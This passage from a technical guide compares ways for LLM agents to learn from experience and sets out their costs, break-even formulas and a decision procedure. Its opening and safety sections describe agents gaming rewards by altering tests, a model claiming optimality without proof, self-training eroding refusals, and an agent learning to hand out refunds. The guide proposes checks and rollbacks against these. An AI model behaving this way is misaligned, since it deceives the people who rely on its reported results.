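| 5 | 84% | 90% |

The agent's honest success rate stays at 40%. In real training, honest ability usually improves too, but the measured score alone can't distinguish this agent from one that is learning to program.

Online reinforcement learning can also reinforce cheating. GRPO pushes the agent hardest toward rare successes, even when it succeeded by altering the tests. The updated agent then generates the next group of rollouts, and it is more likely to alter the tests again.

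A filter that examines how the agent worked, as the graders behind *ClawTrack* and *Meta-Task* try to do, can catch some of this, but only if it checks for the right faults. In all ten of its attempts at Cheng and colleagues' cutting problem, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed without proof that its solution was optimal. A filter that checked only the quality of the answer would have let that claim through every time, and a student model trained on those attempts would never have seen an honest alternative.

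Weight training can also erode safety even when nothing in the data looks harmful. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. A computer-use agent that trained on tasks built around its own recent failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites. Agents that learn through text and agents that learn through weight training therefore both need tests with unsafe requests. The main advantage of text is that a team can trace and undo the change.

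### Checks for each method

| Method | What to log | What to review | When to roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Each note, with the attempts before and after it | Notes that came before a success, and every note before an action that the agent can't undo | Drop the notes if the agent repeats a failed sequence or turns right answers wrong |
| ExpeL and other text stores | Every change to a lesson, the attempts behind it, and the tasks that had it in the prompt | New lessons, and the ones that the agent uses most | Restore the last good copy if held-out success falls or the agent carries out more unsafe requests |
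| FireAct and AgentTuning | The teacher, prompt and success check behind each trajectory, and the data behind each model | A random sample of successes, read in full | Return to the earlier model if it does better on related tasks or unsafe requests |
| Online reinforcement learning | Each part of the reward, regular saved versions, and sample rollouts | The rollouts with the highest reward, and any new way of succeeding | Return to an earlier version if the reward rises but an independent check doesn't |

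When lessons are stored as text, the log should record every addition, refinement, merger, split and deletion. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) recommends this as one of eight safeguards. Without such a log, nobody can find the later lessons that grew out of a bad one. The team should also restore or check the attempts made while the bad lesson was in use. Mao and colleagues checked separately whether the agent had saved an unsafe skill, retrieved it and done harm by following it. A team can use the same three checks to tell whether a fault lies in writing, retrieving or using a lesson.

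A program can do the first check of new skills. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) warns that even well-meant skills may contain passwords, paths that exist on only one computer, or unsafe commands. A simple scan can find many of these, but it won't find a lesson that is right in one setting and wrong in another. For example, one of Shao and colleagues' agents wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records, where it left in the ages and postal codes that could identify a patient.

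Ambiguous test requests are better at exposing such gaps. *StructureClaw* (2026) describes an audit of 43 engineering skills that tested each with two prompts, one ordinary and one that lacked information or was at the edge of what the skill covers. The biggest weakness was handling failures in 15 skills and handling unusual cases in 14. Each skill got one revision aimed at its biggest weakness, and three judges voted on whether to keep the revision. The votes don't show whether the agent does better with the revised skill, so a team should measure that too.

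Reading a small sample of the training data rules out only common faults. If 60 random trajectories contain no fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 5% (roughly 3 divided by the number read, at 95% confidence), or 25 bad examples in FireAct's 500 trajectories. A fault in 1% of the data has only a 45% chance of appearing in a sample of 60. Searching the whole set as well for specific actions, such as edits to test files or attempts to open an answer key, can catch rarer faults.

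The tests with unsafe requests should begin as soon as the agent starts learning. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran theirs every 20 tasks. Unsafe behaviour rose sharply early on, and no model returned to its original level by itself.

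## What each method costs and how to choose

Reflexion requires extra work while the agent is in use, whereas the other methods require most of theirs beforehand, in the form of practice, attempts by a teacher model, or training. The table lists what each method needs.

| Method | Successes needed | Live interaction before use | Retries during use | Success signal | Access to weights | Do lessons carry to other tasks? | Main failure |
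|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | None | None | Yes | After every attempt in use | No | No, each note serves one task | Repeats its mistake, or spoils right answers when the signal is weak |
| ExpeL | Some of its own, from practice | Practice tasks, with retries | No | During practice | No | Yes, to similar tasks | Vague or wrong rules, and examples of the wrong kind of task |
| FireAct | About 500 from a teacher | The teacher's attempts only | No | When filtering the teacher's attempts | Yes, or a provider's tuning service | To similar questions | Collapses on new types of task |
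| AgentTuning | 1,866 from a teacher, over six environments | The teacher's attempts only | No | When filtering the teacher's attempts | Yes | Clearly only in the 70B model | Depends on the exact names of commands |
| Online reinforcement learning | None in advance, but some rollouts must succeed | Thousands of its own rollouts | No | For every training rollout | Yes | Mostly to tasks like the training ones | Learns nothing if every rollout fails, or exploits a flaw in the reward |

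### What retries cost

When Zhao and colleagues reran Reflexion on ALFWorld, the agent had solved 40.3% of the tasks after its first attempt, and 47.8%, 52.2% and 54.4% after one, two and three retries. It retried only unsolved tasks, so the average task took 1 + 0.597 + 0.522 + 0.478 ≈ 2.6 attempts.

| | Attempts | Newly solved tasks | Attempts per newly solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 134 | 54 | 2.5 |
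| First retry | 80 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Second retry | 70 | 6 | 11.7 |
| Third retry | 64 | 3 | 21.3 |
| Reflexion in total | 348 | 73 | 4.8 |
| ExpeL, one attempt | 134 | 79 | 1.7 |

Each retry is worth less than the one before, because earlier retries fix the easier failures. If $c$ is the cost of an attempt, $v$ the value of a solved task and $p$ the chance that the next retry succeeds, another retry is worth making only if $pv > c$. On the third retry $p$ was 3/64, so a solved task had to be worth more than 21 times the cost of an attempt.

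The table counts ExpeL's single attempt at each test task but leaves out its practice. If practice on 67 tasks went as the Reflexion rerun did, it took about 174 attempts, plus some 20 calls to GPT-4 to write the rules. There were only 67 test tasks, so ExpeL used about 3.6 attempts per test task including practice, more than Reflexion did. Practice saves 1.6 attempts on every later task, so it takes about 110 tasks to make up for the practice attempts. A team with 50 tasks would do better to retry failed tasks, if it can.

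### What worked examples cost

Ferraz and colleagues used Ministral 3-8B on ALFWorld to measure how much worked examples add to each prompt. The success rates below come from their main tests without fine-tuning, where the examples stayed the same throughout a task.

| Past attempts in the prompt | Prompt tokens per step | Steps per task | Tokens read per task | Time for 134 tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
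| 0 | 490 | 48.0 | 23,500 | 2,770 s | 4.5% |
| 1 | 1,852 | 34.4 | 63,700 | 2,720 s | 39.3% |
| 2 | 3,097 | 29.8 | 92,300 | 2,928 s | 51.0% |
| 4 | 5,598 | 25.7 | 143,900 | 3,556 s | 64.2% |

With two examples, the agent read about four times as many tokens but took only 6% longer, because it finished in fewer steps and the software could reuse its work on the unchanged part of the prompt. The examples would save fewer steps over a baseline that solved more tasks, because much of the saving here comes from the agent no longer running unsuccessfully until it hits the step limit.

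Customers of a hosted model can get a similar benefit from prompt caching, a discount for text that the provider has processed recently. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from late 2026, gives GPT-6.2 Sol's prices per million input tokens as $2.00 without caching, $2.50 to store text in the cache for 30 minutes, and $0.10 to read it from the cache. Two examples add about 2,600 tokens to each step, which over 30 steps costs 15.6 cents without caching and 1.4 cents with it.

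### FireAct's 2023 bill

FireAct removes the examples from the prompt altogether. Chen and colleagues paid $0.0022 per question for their fine-tuned GPT-3.5, compared with $0.0026 for the same model with ReAct examples. An answer took 2.7 seconds instead of 9.0. A training run cost about $10, so the saving of $0.0004 per question repays the run after

$$\frac{10}{0.0026 - 0.0022} = 25{,}000 \text{ questions}.$$

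Because the published prices are rounded, the true saving could be from $0.0003 to $0.0005, which puts the answer between 20,000 and 33,000 questions. Over 25,000 questions, users would also wait about 44 hours less in total.

The saving was small because OpenAI charged eight times as much per token for the tuned model. The tuned agent was still cheaper, so it must have used only about a ninth as many tokens. At equal prices per token, the savings would have covered the cost of the run after about 4,300 questions.

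Prompt caching has since weakened this argument for fine-tuning. Suppose the tuned agent reads one unit of text and the prompted agent reads 9.5, of which 8.5 are the same examples every time. If cached text costs a twentieth of the normal price, the examples cost only as much as about 0.4 units of uncached text. The tuned model then saves money only if its tokens cost less than about 1.4 times as much as the ordinary model's.

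The $10 also excludes the cost of the roughly 1,200 attempts GPT-4 made to produce the training data. If each attempt cost 20 times as much as one by the prompted GPT-3.5, the data cost about $62, and the break-even point rises from 25,000 questions to about 180,000.

### The general break-even formula

Most teams fine-tune to get more answers right as well as to save money. Let $c_0$ and $c_1$ be the cost per task before and after the change, $s_0$ and $s_1$ the success rates, $v$ the value of turning a failure into a success, and $F$ the cost of making the change. The change pays for itself after

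$$N^* = \frac{F}{(c_0 - c_1) + v\,(s_1 - s_0)}$$

tasks. If the denominator is zero or negative, it never does.

For methods that learn from a teacher,

$$F = \frac{n\,c_T}{s_T} + \text{training} + \text{testing},$$

where $n$ is the number of successes needed, $c_T$ the cost of one teacher attempt and $s_T$ the teacher's success rate. Hard tasks push this up quickly. FireAct used about 2.4 attempts per success, while Zeng and colleagues used about seven instructions per trajectory, and 192 on Mind2Web.

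The table shows how much the 7.8 points that FireAct's GPT-3.5 gained on HotpotQA matter:

| Value of one more right answer | Questions to repay $10 | Questions to repay $72, with the teacher's data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25,000 | 180,000 |
| 1 cent | 8,500 | 61,000 |
| 10 cents | 1,200 | 8,800 |

Even if a correct answer is worth only one cent, FireAct's extra accuracy is worth about twice what it saves on tokens. But in Han and colleagues' replication with 162 trajectories, ChatGPT's score fell by about 4 points, and a loss that large would cancel the whole saving at the same one-cent value.

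### Prices in late 2026

All of those figures are from 2023. These are prices per million tokens for running current models, from OpenAI and Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna, at the discounted "Flex" rate | $0.05 | $0.005 | $0.25 |
| Inkling 2 Small | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.00 |

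OpenAI is winding down its Flex discount. Standard service costs twice the Flex price for the other models on its list, so it probably does for Luna too.

Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA is now cheap. As of July 2026, Together AI charges $0.48 per million training tokens for models of up to 16 billion parameters, $1.50 for up to 69 billion and $2.90 for up to 100 billion, according to CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing*. Training on preference pairs, as ETO does, costs 2.5 times as much. Tinker, a rival service from Thinking Machines, has charged $0.44 per million tokens to train Qwen3-8B since 17 July, according to Huynh's *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026). Huynh estimates that this is two to four times the cost of the raw computing power for a small model.

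Suppose a team trains an 8B model on 500 successes of 2,000 tokens each, going through the data three times. Training on those 3 million tokens costs $1.44. The teacher costs far more. If one attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000, it costs 20 cents, and 1,200 attempts cost $240. GPT-6.2 Sol would do the same work for $60. Since saving money on the training run makes little difference, it makes sense to train several times on the same data and compare the results.

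Tools can cost more than the model. OpenAI charges one cent per web search, not counting the tokens that the search returns. FireAct's agent took 3.2 rounds per question and used the last round to answer, so it made about 2.2 searches. Adding chain-of-thought examples to the training data reduced the number of searches to about 1.7. At current prices, this saves half a cent per question, over ten times the token saving that FireAct reported.

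A fine-tuned model also needs somewhere to run. Together AI rents out one copy of a model on an H100 processor for $5.49 an hour, or about $3,950 a month, whether or not anyone uses it. If $H$ is this monthly rent and the tuned model stays in service for $m$ months, a team needs at least

$$\frac{H + F/m}{(c_0 - c_1) + v\,(s_1 - s_0)}$$

tasks a month, with $c_1$ now covering only costs other than the rent.

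The number of months of use matters most for hosted models. FireAct tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026 and will not let existing ones start new training after 6 January 2027. A hosted tuned model also stops working when its base model shuts down. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, which gave owners of tuned versions three months' notice. Rules and examples kept as text can move to the next model, though a team should test them again. A tuned open model keeps running for as long as its owner pays for the hardware.

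### What online training costs

Online reinforcement learning costs much more than imitation. The SkillOS runs of 2026 took about 1,152 processor-hours on ALFWorld and 1,920 on WebShop, or about $6,300 and $10,500 at Together AI's hourly rate. That rate is for running models, and plain hardware is probably cheaper. But doing three runs on ALFWorld to allow for noise would cost about $19,000 at the same rate.

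Smaller runs can be much cheaper. A run of 12,800 ALFWorld attempts, the size worked out earlier, would produce at most 256 million training tokens, which would cost $113 at Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B. Generating the attempts and running the environment would cost extra. If each attempt needed its own small container (an isolated computer in which the agent can run programs), OpenAI's price of 3 cents per session would add $384.

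These figures don't include the work of building an environment that resets reliably and a reward that the agent can't cheat. A team that has neither will probably spend more on building them than on processors.

### Six questions to ask in order

Before considering any of these questions, the team should measure how well the best simple prompt performs on held-out tasks. Otherwise it can't tell whether anything it does later helps.

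1. **Can a failed attempt be safely repeated?** An agent can rerun a program, but it can't take back an email or a payment. If the answer is no, rule out Reflexion in live use. The agent has to learn beforehand, on a copy of the system.
2. **Is success checkable?** If a test, compiler or simulator can decide and question 1 allows it, try plain retries, then add written reflections and keep them only if they do better. If nothing can decide, build a check before anything else, because retries, filtering and rewards all depend on one. Until then, the safer options are a better prompt, advice stored in the manner of ReasoningBank, and Early Experience, which needs expert examples but no reward.
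3. **Do similar tasks recur?** If not, there is nothing to carry over, and retries are the end of the matter. If they do, collect attempts and give the agent the most similar successes, with a short list of rules. Expect practice to pay for itself after roughly a hundred tasks, not ten.
4. **Are the weights accessible?** If not, stay with text. Automatic prompt search is a further option here. GEPA used about 3,900 rollouts on average, which at 5 cents each would cost about $200. If the weights are accessible, fine-tuning becomes worth considering once the break-even formula gives a number that the agent will actually reach.
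5. **Is there a strong teacher, and do its terms allow training on its output?** The provider of a hosted model may forbid customers to train other models on what it writes, and open models have licences that need the same reading. With permission, follow FireAct for one kind of task, and mix in ordinary conversations, as AgentTuning did, if the model must also do other things. Without it, the agent can train on its own successes and on repaired failures, which in Dou and colleagues' tests came within 3 points of training on GPT-4's.
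6. **Is there an environment that resets?** Online reinforcement learning needs one, along with a reward that holds up under pressure. Even then, imitation should come first, and online training should wait until more teacher data has stopped helping.

A "yes" further down the list doesn't cancel the earlier answers. A fine-tuned agent can still retrieve examples and retry.

### A hard bug with tests

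Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix one difficult bug that makes a test fail. The agent can safely make repeated attempts on a copy of the code, and the test checks each result. The bug won't come back once it is fixed, so the choice is between Reflexion and plain retries.

Retrying costs little. Suppose an attempt takes 60 steps, the prompt grows steadily to 80,000 tokens, and the agent writes 20,000 tokens. With caching and a moderately sized container, an attempt would cost about 75 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol and about $2.65 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so three attempts with Sol would cost less than one with Astra. Even if each further retry had only a 3-in-64 chance of success, like the third retry on ALFWorld, a fix with Sol would cost about $16 on average, still less than an hour of a programmer's time.

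The developer should deny the agent access to the test files and read the final change, since a program can pass a test and still be wrong. If the agent repeats an earlier sequence of actions, further money is better spent on a stronger model or a more informative error message.

Three conditions would change the choice. If no test reproduces the bug, the first step is to write one, and the agent's own tests are a poor substitute when they pass wrong code. If the bug appears only in a live database, the agent can't safely retry there and needs a copy. If the same project produces hundreds of similar bugs, it becomes worth storing past fixes or even training a model on that one codebase, as Shen and colleagues did with Django.

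### A hosted model that handles recurring support requests

Suppose a company uses GPT-6.2 Sol to answer 50,000 support requests a month. An agent that has wrongly issued a refund can't try again, and a customer won't sit through four attempts, so the agent can't rely on retries in live use. The company can't train the model, but the requests recur, and it can check practice answers against records of how its staff resolved past requests. These conditions suggest ExpeL's approach, with practice on a copy of the support system.

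Practising on 200 past requests would take about 520 attempts, or $26 at 5 cents each, if the agent needed retries as often as on ALFWorld. Afterwards, the rules and two worked examples might add 3,500 tokens to each prompt. If the agent calls the model ten times per request, those extra tokens cost 7 cents per request without caching and 1.2 cents with it, or about $600 a month.

Suppose a failed request takes a staff member five minutes, at a cost of $2.50. The lessons then pay for themselves if they raise the success rate by half a percentage point. An improvement that small is hard to measure, so the company will find it harder to tell whether the lessons help than to pay for them. It should spend its effort on building a large set of test requests and having someone read the rules.

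The choice depends on the quality of the success signal. If customer ratings are the only measure of success, the agent may learn to hand out refunds, as Shao and colleagues' agent did. Rules that staff write would then be safer than rules the agent learns from practice. Even with a better signal, staff-written rules may be the best start if the work follows a few fixed procedures, as it did in Vatsa and Eiers' phone-support tasks.

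Rules written as text suit a company whose policy changes, because someone can edit them the same day. A smaller model that the company can train suits it better if volume is much higher or if it must keep customer data on its own machines.

### A small model that answers millions of similar queries

Finally, suppose that a company has to answer 3 million short queries a month, all of one kind, with a model whose weights it controls. Each query reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500. Tasks recur, the weights are accessible, and the company has a strong teacher whose terms allow training. FireAct's method fits, with a check on the teacher's answers before training. These are the monthly bills, leaving out caching:

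| Option | Cost per query | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.015 | $45,000 |
| Inkling 2 Small | $0.002 | $6,000 |
| Fine-tuned small model on one rented H100 | fixed rent | $3,950 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Flex rate | $0.000375 | $1,125 |

The tuned model saves about $41,000 a month compared with Sol, which covers the $240 spent on teacher data within hours. It would be cheaper than Sol from about 263,000 queries a month. But Luna is cheaper than the tuned model until volume reaches 10.5 million queries a month, or about half that at the probable standard price. One processor might not keep up with 10.5 million queries a month, which is an average of four a second. The company should test a cheap hosted model with a good prompt before it trains anything. It should fine-tune if that model's answers are worse, if it can't send the data out, or if it can't risk the model being shut down.

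The value of better accuracy can easily exceed the cost of the hardware. A gain of one percentage point gives 30,000 more right answers a month. If each is worth 10 cents, the gain is worth $3,000 a month, nearly the rent on the processor.

The same calculation shows when online reinforcement learning is worth trying. If a $6,300 run raised success by one point, it would pay for itself in about two months at 10 cents per answer, but in 21 months at one cent. Online reinforcement learning also needs an environment that resets and a reliable reward. Both are fairly easy to provide for questions with reference answers and a search tool, but not for queries that only a person can judge, where the company should stop at imitation.

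The main risk of this choice is that fine-tuned models can fail badly on new types of query. If the mix of queries changes often, the company can train the model with retrieved examples in its prompts, as Ferraz and colleagues did, and collect a few successes for each new type. Their prompts were about six times as long as prompts without examples, so training costs more and each processor handles fewer queries. If the types change every week, the company should keep the rules and examples in the prompt of a stronger model, and can fine-tune once the mix of queries is stable.
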